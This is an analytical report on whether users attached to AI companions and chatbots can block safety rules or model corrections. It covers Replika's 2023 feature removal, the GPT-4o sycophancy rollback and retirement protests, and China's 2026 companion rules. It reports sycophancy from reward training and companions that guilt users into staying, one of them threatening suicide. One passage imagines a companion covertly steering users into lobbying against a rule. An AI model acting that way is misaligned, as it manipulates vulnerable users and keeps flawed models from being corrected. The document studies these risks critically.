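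Pressure from users helps to explain why both administrations preferred a sale to a shutdown, but not why the app was rescued when it was. The same users had lost overwhelmingly in the House ten months earlier. The main change was that the new president wanted to save TikTok and controlled enforcement. Meyer (2024) had seen Trump's opposition to the bill as a test of his hold on Republican lawmakers, and most of them voted for it anyway. Trump needed their votes to stop the law, but as president he could delay enforcement without them.

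Trump later credited TikTok with helping him win young voters, so reaching its users may have mattered more to him than their calls had mattered to Congress. Jeffrey Yass, a prominent TikTok investor, also backed conservative groups that opposed the bill. It is hard to say how much votes or money influenced Trump. Investors' interests help explain the form of the settlement, though, because the business was worth far more with its users than without them.

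### When numbers help

Saccharin's many users were able to stop the ban because they had no substitute, the evidence of harm was open to dispute, and Congress could give them what they wanted without repealing a popular cancer law. Diabetes charities, which drew public sympathy, also argued the industry's case. With TikTok, Congress had made up its mind before the app's users heard about the bill. Their numbers helped only once someone with power over enforcement saw an advantage in rescuing the app.

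Copying TikTok's notice would be especially risky for a company that sells AI companions, because rules for companions often rest on the claim that the product has too much influence over lonely or young people. If thousands of these users call Congress because the app prompted them to, legislators may take the calls as evidence for the rule. They would find it harder to dismiss a campaign that disabled or isolated users ran themselves.

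A less visible campaign might avoid the problem. TikTok showed the same notice on many phones, so lawmakers and reporters could see exactly what it had done. An AI companion could bring up a proposed rule in private conversation and describe it differently to each user. The resulting letters would look spontaneous, and legislators could not easily tell whether they were.

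## Replika in 2023: how users come to depend on a companion, and what happened when it changed

People are unlikely to fight for an AI companion they would hardly miss, so the number who rely on one matters more than the number who use one, though most surveys count users. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup study of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, 68 percent had asked it for advice, and 82 percent had used it to look something up.

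About 93 percent of these young people also had at least one strong friendship in person. In most countries, they were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. Almost half of Australians with an AI friend rated it highly, compared with 12 percent in Poland. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, though Gallup could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI or AI had made them lonelier.

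Other surveys suggest a stronger attachment. Research in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found that a third of young people had an AI companion, and that most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026). In the United States, just over half of teenagers used companions at least a few times a month in 2025, but only 13 percent used them daily, according to Gill's *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection*.

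### How many people would miss it

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, comes closer to measuring reliance. It found that 27 percent of American adult internet users had recently used a chatbot for a social or emotional purpose. That group includes people who were only amusing themselves, and just 9 percent of it had used AI for romantic chat. Asked how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24 percent said they would miss it a lot, 40 percent a bit and 36 percent not at all. Rainie and Husser (2026), who ran the survey, report a sample of 1,000 people and a margin of error of just under 4 points.

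About 6.5 percent of online adults (24 percent of 27 percent) would therefore miss it a lot. That is slightly more than the 5 percent of voters who opposed the hypothetical rule in the worked example at the start. But people who would miss it would not necessarily vote on that basis, and few safety rules would stop adults from discussing personal matters with AI altogether.

Eighty-three percent of the companion users had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, while 8 percent had used Character.AI, an app made mainly for companionship. This supports the earlier guess that a constituency would form first among users of general assistants. Eleven percent had also used a chatbot to explore who or what to vote for, so a chatbot that took sides on a bill would already have an audience.

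### How people drift into reliance

Many people start confiding in a chatbot by accident. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a worker who asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about a colleague. The chatbot replies immediately and sympathetically, so the worker may bring it the next problem too. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, because each choice makes the same choice more likely next time.

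Their main evidence is a 28-day study, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. The researchers assigned one group personal topics and another non-personal topics, and let a third talk about anything. At the start and end of the study, they asked participants whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

| Assigned topic | Change in preference for humans | Change in preference for AI |
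|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | Negligible | Negligible |

The result is more convincing because the non-personal group talked to ChatGPT just as often and hardly changed. The open-ended group shifted towards AI even though nobody had asked its members to confide in ChatGPT. But participants reported what they would prefer, which may differ from what they do. Someone can also prefer to take a problem to a chatbot and still manage well without one. The study shows how reliance might begin, but a month is too short to show how far it goes.

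### Companions that say they need their users

Some companions also discourage users from leaving. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with an AI companion as young adults, and 13 of them shared extracts from their chats. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him. When a man told his companion that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Companions also tended to end each message with a question, so conversations had no natural stopping point.

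In the most extreme case, a character on Character.AI threatened suicide when a woman tried to break up with it. A user had based the character on a mentally ill man in a book, so the threat may have come more from the book than from any company plan to keep her. Chen and Hiniker emphasise the companies' profit motive, but the chats aren't enough to establish why a companion behaved as it did. The researchers recruited partly by approaching people who had posted about their relationships online, whose experiences may have been unusual. Six of the sixteen participants had ended their relationships, so leaving was possible.

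A companion that seems to need its user could change why people oppose a safety rule. Pensioners wrote to Congress about their own cheques, but companion users may feel that they are protecting someone else. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who worried about what would happen to their companion if they could no longer talk to it. A user like that might feel a duty to oppose a shutdown.

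People can have these feelings even when they know the companion is software. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to be by or about teenagers. Some users described guilt or grief over a companion they knew was artificial. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so the study cannot show how common such feelings are.

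### What users gain

Users often have good reasons for their attachment. In the Elon survey, 77 percent of companion users said they often or sometimes felt better after interacting with AI, and 16 percent said they felt worse. One respondent, isolated by health conditions, relied on AI to meet their social needs. The teenagers' posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied also describe finding comfort, exploring identity and rehearsing difficult conversations.

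The effect on loneliness may depend on how long people use a companion. Moen (2026) reviews the evidence in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, on the website of the app company Veisund. In experiments the review describes, people felt less lonely after a short session with a companion, and the benefit was similar to that of a conversation with another human. But a study that followed over 2,000 adults for a year found that heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness. Lonelier people also turned to chatbots more, so loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other.

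Gill argues that the benefits and risks are greatest for the same vulnerable people. In a British survey, a quarter of vulnerable children said they would rather talk to AI than to a real person, compared with 12 percent of other children. A ban could take away the only listener some of them regularly talk to. So a user who says a safety rule would hurt them may be right, even if the rule protects someone else in a very similar position.

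### Replika removes a feature

Replika, which the San Francisco company Luka launched in 2017, gives each user a customised companion. Roughly half of users had a romantic relationship with their Replika. Basic conversation was free. A subscription, which cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, let users choose a relationship such as partner or spouse and engage in erotic role-play, which ranged from flirting to explicit sexual messages.

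On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data immediately. It cited reports that minors could reach sexual content through the app. Luka had 20 days to comply with the authority's requirements or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) describe what happened next in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users worldwide, although the order concerned only Italians' data. Companions that had previously joined in now replied "let's change the subject". Luka had not warned users, who were unsure why the change had happened or how long it would last. Some wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

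On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to their original Replika, including erotic role-play.

### How strongly users reacted

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Posts rose from 93 a day before Replika removed erotic roleplay to 374 a day after, and negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same period of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal probably caused the increase. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, and posts with phrases suggesting mental health problems rose from 4 to 63.

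Software sorted the posts by emotion and made mistakes. When the researchers read 100 posts it had labelled sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the loss of the companion. The 3,784 people who posted were also fewer than 2 in 1,000 of Replika's roughly 2.5 million active users. Other users may have been just as upset and said nothing, but many had probably never used the feature.

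Two surveys measured users' attachment to Replika. In the first, 101 forum members rated their relationship with Replika as closer and more satisfying than the one with a close friend, though not the one with a close relative. In the second, 120 users imagined losing various things they valued and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. Replika scored 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. Users expected to be about as disappointed to lose a favourite app as to lose Replika, but to mourn Replika more. Both surveys recruited through online communities for Replika users, which probably attract the most devoted ones.

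### When a companion stops being itself

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the grief to identity discontinuity, a user's sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. People judge whether someone is still the same person largely by moral character and personality, so a companion can seem to be gone even if its name and face haven't changed.

The researchers tested this in two experiments, with 320 and 302 users of various companion apps. Each participant read about one imaginary update and rated how much they would mourn their original companion.

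| Experiment | Imaginary update | Average mourning (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| First | No change | 8 |
| First | No change, with an option to go back | 16 |
| First | Companion becomes cold and rejects the user | 51 |
| First | Companion becomes cold, with an option to go back | 39 |
| Second | No change | 14 |
| Second | Companion understands language better | 21 |
| Second | Companion can also love hundreds of other users at once | 40 |

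The option to go back reduced mourning for the cold companion, but by less than a quarter. In the second experiment, participants agreed that the companion who loved hundreds of others was technically more capable, yet they mourned the old one. Participants were reacting to a few sentences about an imaginary update, so the results are weak evidence of how strong real grief would be or how long it would last. Still, most people in the first experiment saw their companion as a friend, which suggests that the reaction to Replika's change was not only about sex.

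This is a problem for anyone trying to correct a misaligned companion. If a company retrains a sycophantic model to flatter less, its users may experience the new version much as these participants imagined the cold one. Telling them that it is more accurate may not console them. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that companies let users return to the original companion, which is reasonable when the change was a matter of taste. But if the original reinforced a user's delusions, that user may be among the first to return to it.

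### The company gave way, but the regulator did not

On the scale of outcomes, Replika's users won an exemption for existing users. Luka restored the feature for people who had lost it but kept the restriction for newcomers, who had no earlier companion to miss. Americans born in 1960 were in a similar position, because they never had a full pension at 65 to lose. The exemption depended on when people had joined, not on their age, so by itself it did not help the children the Italian order was meant to protect.

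The Garante continued its investigation and found that Luka had no legal basis for processing users' data and no age-verification system, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million* adds that the privacy policy referred to consent and contractual necessity without specifying which applied to which use of the data.

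The authority fined Luka €5 million in April 2025, a quarter of the €20 million it had threatened. According to the Garante's *AI* (2025), an appeal was pending when the authority announced the fine in May, and the authority had opened another investigation into how Luka trained the model behind Replika. Nothing in the case suggests that users' protests influenced the regulator.

Users had little reason to pressure the Garante. Many did not know why their companions had changed, so they could not connect the loss to a regulator. Those who did know could see that Italy had not required Luka to remove the feature in other countries. Most users also could not vote in Italy, and voters do not elect the data protection authority. Luka, however, could restore the feature at any time.

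Luka also had money at stake. It depended on subscriptions and found most of its customers by word of mouth, so angry posts on Reddit threatened its current income and future growth. Lifetime subscribers had already paid, so they could not threaten to cancel, but they could demand refunds. De Freitas and colleagues did not study Luka's decision, so it's impossible to say how much the protests contributed to it. The exemption fits a commercial motive, because it gave the feature back to the customers most likely to want a refund.

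No trade association or company paid for the protest, whereas the diet food industry had paid for the one over saccharin. Users protested on Reddit and Discord, where false names protected them from the stigma that would have made it hard for them to lobby a legislature.

Some users looked for ways around the new filters instead of protesting, much as Chinese users have since tried to rebuild companions they lost. These workarounds can weaken a constituency, because people who recover their companion privately have less reason to campaign on behalf of other users.

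## GPT-4o: restored in 2025, retired in 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it became the default model in ChatGPT for most users. In the launch demonstration, the model laughed at jokes and let people interrupt it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted one word, "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI's voice. Some users went on to confide in GPT-4o late at night, and others treated it as a partner, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

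OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. In August 2025 it restored the model within days in response to protests, but in February 2026 similar protests did not bring it back. Because the model and the company were the same both times, comparing the two withdrawals makes it easier to identify what else had changed.

### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

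The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write responses and scores them with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, is safe and pleases users. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

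As a simplified example, suppose an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If users' ratings make up a fifth of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. The flattering answer wins whenever users' ratings count for more than a third of the total, even though nobody has decided to reward flattery.

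OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

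The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The correction met none of the resistance that came later. Users had complained about the flattery, and nobody had more than a few days to grow attached to the new version.

### Whether the older version was also misaligned

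The rollback did not settle whether the older GPT-4o was safe. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's plan to kill himself. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) counts at least seven more lawsuits related to suicide. 量子位 reports that seven suits filed together in November 2025 alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations.

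Some evidence comes from outside the courts. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. In dozens of them, a tiny share, ChatGPT made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe it. Some of the conversations predate GPT-4o. People also choose which conversations to post, so the analysis cannot show how common the problem was.

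By OpenAI's own account, the April update was misaligned, but it is disputed whether the version that users later fought for was too. Its possible faults were closely tied to its attractions, because a warm reply that reassures someone with an ordinary worry may confirm the fears of someone who is losing touch with reality.

Many of GPT-4o's defenders reject this description. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) calls the model a "cognitive prosthetic" that helps autistic and disabled users organise their thoughts and deal with other people. Both descriptions could be accurate for different users.

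### August 2025: OpenAI gives way

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it retired several older models, including GPT-4o. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes the release notes that listed them. OpenAI wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with one system that chose a model for the user.

Users filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit with complaints. Some had lost a tool they had built their work around, and others had lost a confidant. In a post that received 10,000 upvotes, one user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

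Altman promised on 8 August that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, according to a user's *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*. OpenAI restored the model within days. Altman admitted it had been a mistake to suddenly retire models people depended on for work, and soon promised plenty of notice before any future retirement.

Restoring GPT-4o was a reversal on the scale of outcomes, although only for paying users. Like Replika, OpenAI gave in to customers who could cancel their subscriptions.

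### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and sorted the complaints into ten categories, which could overlap. About 27 percent of posts showed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent showed dependence on it for work. Six percent showed both, so nearly half of the posts showing dependence for work also expressed attachment. More than half of all posts fitted none of the categories.

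Lai then asked why unhappy users began to demand rights. She used word lists to identify posts containing mentions of lost choice, protests based on rights or consent, and expressions of grief or betrayal. Rights-based protest appeared in 27.7 percent of the posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9 percent of the others. Grief or betrayal was also somewhat more common in the posts about lost choice, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

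| Language about lost choice | Posts | Rights-based protest | Protest about grief or betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only implied | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive, such as "forced" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

The 51.6 percent figure is only 16 of 31 posts, and Lai treats it as suggestive. A person who writes that a company "forced" a change on them is also likely to write about rights, so the two measures may partly capture the same complaint. About 210 of the roughly 230 posts that used the language of rights did not explicitly mention a loss of choice, although the word lists probably missed some that did. Lai concludes that the removal of choice turned individual grievances into a collective protest. The numbers are consistent with that, but they measure only which kinds of language appeared together.

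The posts came from 381 accounts, an average of about four each, so a few prolific users could have shifted the percentages. People on X also write for an audience and may exaggerate their grief.

Lai's explanation of why users protested instead of leaving is more useful. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between exit, in which unhappy customers leave, and voice, in which they stay and complain. Many of the protesters believed that their companion existed only in GPT-4o. One, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Users who felt this way could not replace their companion with a competitor's chatbot, so their only option was to pressure OpenAI. The most attached users are therefore closer to pensioners than they first appear, because they too cannot get what they want anywhere else.

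### Attachment and the time left to correct a model

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese posts with 76 English ones from 8 and 9 August, mostly from X. He found that 78 percent of the Japanese posts expressed attachment, compared with 38 percent of the English ones. The English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of how OpenAI ran the service. Naito attributes the difference to culture, on the theory that Japanese people tend to define themselves more through their relationships.

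Naito sorted the posts and had GPT-5 sort them separately, an odd choice because many of the posts were complaints about GPT-5. They disagreed on 27 posts, and Naito made the final decision on those. Ambiguous posts went into whichever category had the stronger emotional tone, which may have raised the figures for attachment. Even so, a 40-point gap is too large to plausibly be a sampling accident. But the gap is between two sets of posts, and people who post about a retired chatbot may differ from other users in each country.

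Naito also claims that attachment rapidly narrows the "governance window", when a company or regulator can still change a model's behaviour effectively. This is close to the argument about lock-in, but the study did not test it, because it recorded what people wrote over two days and not whether the model had become harder to change. A proper test would follow several models with different levels of user attachment and record which corrections went ahead. Naito avoided a longer study because OpenAI kept altering GPT-5 without saying so, and later posts might have been about what was in effect a different model. That is a fair reason, but the claim still rests on a single episode.

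The episode fits a modest version of the claim, since users' attachment to GPT-4o led OpenAI to restore it that August. But OpenAI withdrew the model six months later, so the attachment delayed its withdrawal without preventing it.

### A partial correction

In the meantime, OpenAI tried something less drastic. In September 2025, users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that a different model sometimes answered when they raised emotional or sensitive subjects. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that an automatic router was sending conversations with signs of acute distress to models better able to handle them. Later that autumn, OpenAI revised its published guidelines for model behaviour to discourage replies that foster isolation or emotional reliance.

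Users started a new petition asking OpenAI to stop substituting other models for GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described this routing as a safety measure, and OpenAI kept it. According to the #keep4o movement, Altman conceded in October that the restrictions had been too strict and said later that month that OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o.

The router addressed the suspected fault more directly than retiring GPT-4o would have, because it changed only the conversations that seemed most dangerous. Protests did not stop the router, and it made GPT-4o less worth keeping for people who wanted the model for those conversations.

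### February 2026: OpenAI holds firm

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. An online petition to keep the model, started in April 2025, passed 20,000 signatures. Users posted proof that they had cancelled their subscriptions and flooded the comments on an Altman livestream. The #keep4o movement threatened a mass cancellation unless OpenAI met its demands by 12 February.

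OpenAI retired GPT-4o on schedule. Two weeks later, just over thirty people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. The second protest had no effect, so the model's users won a delay of about six months in all.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Use of GPT-4o | Default model for most users until that week | 0.1% of users a day, by OpenAI's count |
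| Replacement | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, with adjustable warmth |
| Wrongful death suits | None until after the restoration | Several pending |
| Outcome | Reversal for paying users | No effect |

OpenAI (2026) emphasised low use in explaining the retirement. The #keep4o movement called the 0.1 percent figure misleading because it thought OpenAI had counted about 800 million users, most of whom had free accounts and could not choose GPT-4o. If the movement was right about the total, 0.1 percent would be about 800,000 people, around forty times the number who had signed the petition.

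OpenAI had also helped to make the number small by making newer models the default and routing some of GPT-4o's conversations to other models. In a survey that the #Keep4o Community (2026) describes, 97 percent of former users gave this routing as one reason for leaving. The respondents were mostly committed supporters, so the share among all former users is probably lower. But the sequence suggests that a company can retire a popular model with little risk by restoring it as an option, steering most people towards something newer, and waiting until few users are left to object.

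Having a better replacement probably helped OpenAI retire GPT-4o. OpenAI said that complaints from August had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. Opposition from saccharin's users had been hard to overcome partly because they had no substitute. Most ChatGPT users now had one they could accept, even if the remaining supporters of GPT-4o did not.

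The 15 days' notice is a weaker explanation. It made the second retirement less of a shock, but it also gave users time to organise and added to their anger, because they considered it a breach of Altman's promise.

The role of legal risk is harder to judge. The lawsuits gave OpenAI a stronger legal reason to remove GPT-4o than it had in early August. But OpenAI did not mention them in its announcement, and it retired several other models on the same day. It also kept GPT-4o available through its API, which lets software developers build OpenAI's models into their own products. The lawsuits may have strengthened a decision that OpenAI would have made anyway.

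The protesters had probably also lost some of their original allies. The sudden change in August disrupted work as well as companionship, and OpenAI said that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative projects to another model. By February, those subscribers had had six months to switch. The users most attached to GPT-4o were left to campaign largely on their own, like Norway's slot machine operators after the charities accepted a different source of income.

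### From protest to politics

Volunteers ran most of the campaign, and no company appears to have paid for it. OpenAI, the company with the most obvious interest in GPT-4o's users, was the campaigners' opponent. Campaigners began taking their case to governments around the time of the second retirement.

- **Federal authorities:** In February 2026 the movement called on the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate banking committee to investigate OpenAI for deceiving consumers.
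- **State attorneys general:** The same month, supporters published a survey of 645 people, prepared for the justice departments of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.
- **European consumer bodies:** In March, #keep4o's *EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* (2026) explained how subscribers in 29 countries could complain, and included a template email in three languages.
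- **The United Nations:** Supporters sent a submission to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to meet in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to IHRB's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

The survey was the movement's most ambitious attempt to produce evidence. Sixty-five percent of respondents with disabilities called GPT-4o a significant or essential aid, and 75 percent of users said their relationships with other people had improved while they had stable access to it. The movement compared the benefit to that of antidepressants. But the survey relied on respondents' recollections of how their lives had changed, and it had no comparison group. Every respondent who had tried GPT-5.2 said it failed to meet their accessibility needs, which suggests that the survey reached few people who had switched happily.

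The movement also overstated Lai's work. It said in a press release that Lai had proved the protest was "mathematically predictable", but Lai had reported associations in a set of posts and warned against treating them as causal.

European law offered the protesters less than they wanted. Under the directive that the guide relies on, a company that changes a digital service must tell customers in advance and let them cancel free of charge if the change does them more than minor harm. But these users wanted to keep the old model. The guide told them to ask for GPT-4o back or for a partial refund, and acknowledged that mediation was voluntary.

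The submission was one of about 1,600 written contributions to the UN, according to *Setting the Scene*, the UN's transcript of the opening session. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on a Google developer forum, describes the submission's argument that AI policy favours institutions and credentials over the people affected by decisions. The post's author wanted Google to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro for the same reasons. The only visible reply suggested using the official feedback form.

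### What the movement asked for

In May 2026 the #Keep4o Community sent OpenAI a dossier proposing a "legacy tier" that subscribers would pay extra for, with a daily usage limit to control costs. OpenAI would keep GPT-4o unchanged, which the group described as a feature.

This would be a reasonable bargain if the model were safe. But if it were misaligned, its most devoted users would be paying the company never to correct it, and the contract would come close to locking the misalignment in. The movement had also asked for a "safety waiver" that would let users avoid the router.

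The dossier included an analysis of 61,846 posts. Of those with a clear theme, 44 percent were about OpenAI's power and its decisions to retire models, and 38 percent were about the model's value and the experience of using it. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, however, the most common reason was a trusted relationship, at 36 percent. Users of this general assistant argued mostly about choice and accountability, which seemed likely given the stigma around chatbot relationships, but attachment was still a strong motive. An AI model did much of the sorting, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

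In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone could run it. It wanted the version from March 2025, the month before the sycophantic update. If OpenAI wouldn't publish the weights, the coalition asked it at least to promise not to delete the model. The coalition noted that OpenAI itself had rated the model low-risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomy. Those ratings don't measure emotional harm, and nobody could recall the model once people had copied it.

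量子位 reports that OpenAI had not replied by 11 October 2026. The main petition had 23,930 signatures, while a February petition for the model's weights had 472. The filings are not known to have led to any investigation, hearing or bill. Florida's attorney general took the opposite side and sued OpenAI for allegedly concealing ChatGPT's dangers, according to his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. GPT-4o is also due to be removed from the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

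This failure is weaker evidence about users' ability to block a safety rule than it might seem. Gun owners and saccharin users usually won when Congress did nothing or delayed a decision, whereas GPT-4o's users needed a government to make OpenAI keep selling a model it no longer wanted to sell. If a safety rule were proposed, they would only need to help stop it, and OpenAI might be on their side. They would also start with mailing lists, a survey and some experience dealing with regulators, none of which they had in August 2025.

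### How companies retire models now

OpenAI has not restored GPT-4o since retiring it in 2026, but it has often given longer notice when retiring other models. In May 2026 it announced that o3 would leave ChatGPT after 90 days and GPT-4.5 after 30. Both were available only to paying users and were little used by then, so the extra time cost OpenAI relatively little.

Longer notice has not ended the protests. In November OpenAI gave a month's notice that it would retire two of ChatGPT's voice modes, and a petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), asked it to keep the older mode and its nine voices. Later that month, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that fans of that model were calling its retirement painful and its successor, GPT-6.2, inferior. Some of this is the ordinary annoyance that follows any software change, but a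 company that replaces its models every few months will also keep creating groups of people who want the previous one back.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. In August 2025, just before GPT-4o's first retirement, about 200 people held a mock funeral in San Francisco for Anthropic's Claude 3 models. That November, the company promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retiring it and records the answers, including any preferences the model expresses about future models. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users.

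Storing a retired model's weights exposes nobody to its faults and lets the company bring the model back if it turns out to have been harmless. It may also make the retirement feel less final. Keeping the model available to subscribers, however, is effectively an exemption for existing users, and it leaves them exposed to any faults the model has.

Requiring long notice could similarly delay the removal of a flawed model. After the first GPT-4o protest, Platformer argued that users should get at least several months' warning unless a model poses a catastrophic risk. A sycophantic model would probably not qualify for that exception. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic April 2025 update after about three days, but a firm promise of 90 days' notice would have kept it in place until late July.

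## China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services

On 10 April 2026, five Chinese government agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services. The rules took effect on 15 July and applied to a whole industry at once, when many people were already attached to an AI companion. By contrast, Italy's order against Replika concerned one company, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o by its own choice.

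Many users had made their companions inside general chatbots. Doubao, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, let people create characters, called agents, with a chosen personality and voice. Some based them on game characters, former partners or dead relatives. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that Doubao had over 8 million agents and 26 million monthly users in May 2024. By June 2026 it had 382 million monthly users. There is no newer count of agents, and some people had made several, so it is unknown how many people were attached to one.

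A survey by the research institute of Tencent, another Chinese technology company, found that more than 70 percent of young internet users had experienced AI dependency at some point and about 23 percent relied on AI regularly or habitually, according to The Star's *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken* (2026). The first figure is so high that it probably includes a lot of mild reliance.

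### What the rules require

The Measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide sustained emotional interaction. Customer service, work, education and research tools are exempt unless they involve such interaction, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa.

The rules bar companies from pleasing users so excessively that they cause emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. This comes close to outlawing sycophancy, but only where it does that kind of harm. Companies also may not make it a goal of their service to replace human contact.

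Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, but adults may still have a virtual partner. American lawmakers have also used 18 as the cutoff. A 15-year-old in Shanghai told The Information that she saw her Doubao companion as family and even as a lover, the kind of relationship the rule forbids.

Several other duties matter to people who already have a companion:

- Users must be able to copy and delete their chat records.
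- A company must tell users before it ends a service, or announce the end promptly if it could not warn them.
- Someone the company identifies as a minor must have a way to appeal, and the company must set deadlines for answering complaints.
- Users must get a reminder about the time after every two hours of continuous use.
- A companion must stop when the user asks to leave, and may not prolong the conversation to keep them.

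### What changed after consultation

The Cyberspace Administration published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. The draft text, in Huanqiu's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), differs from the final rules in several ways.

| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Emotional interaction | Sustained emotional interaction, with listed exemptions |
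| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; guardian's consent for other companions under age 14 |
| Older users | No simulated relatives | No such ban |
| Users threatening suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The company intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Two hours of continuous use | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
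| Chat records | Right to delete | Right to copy and delete |
| Training AI on chats | Separate consent for any chat data | Separate consent for sensitive personal data |
| Fines | No amounts | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

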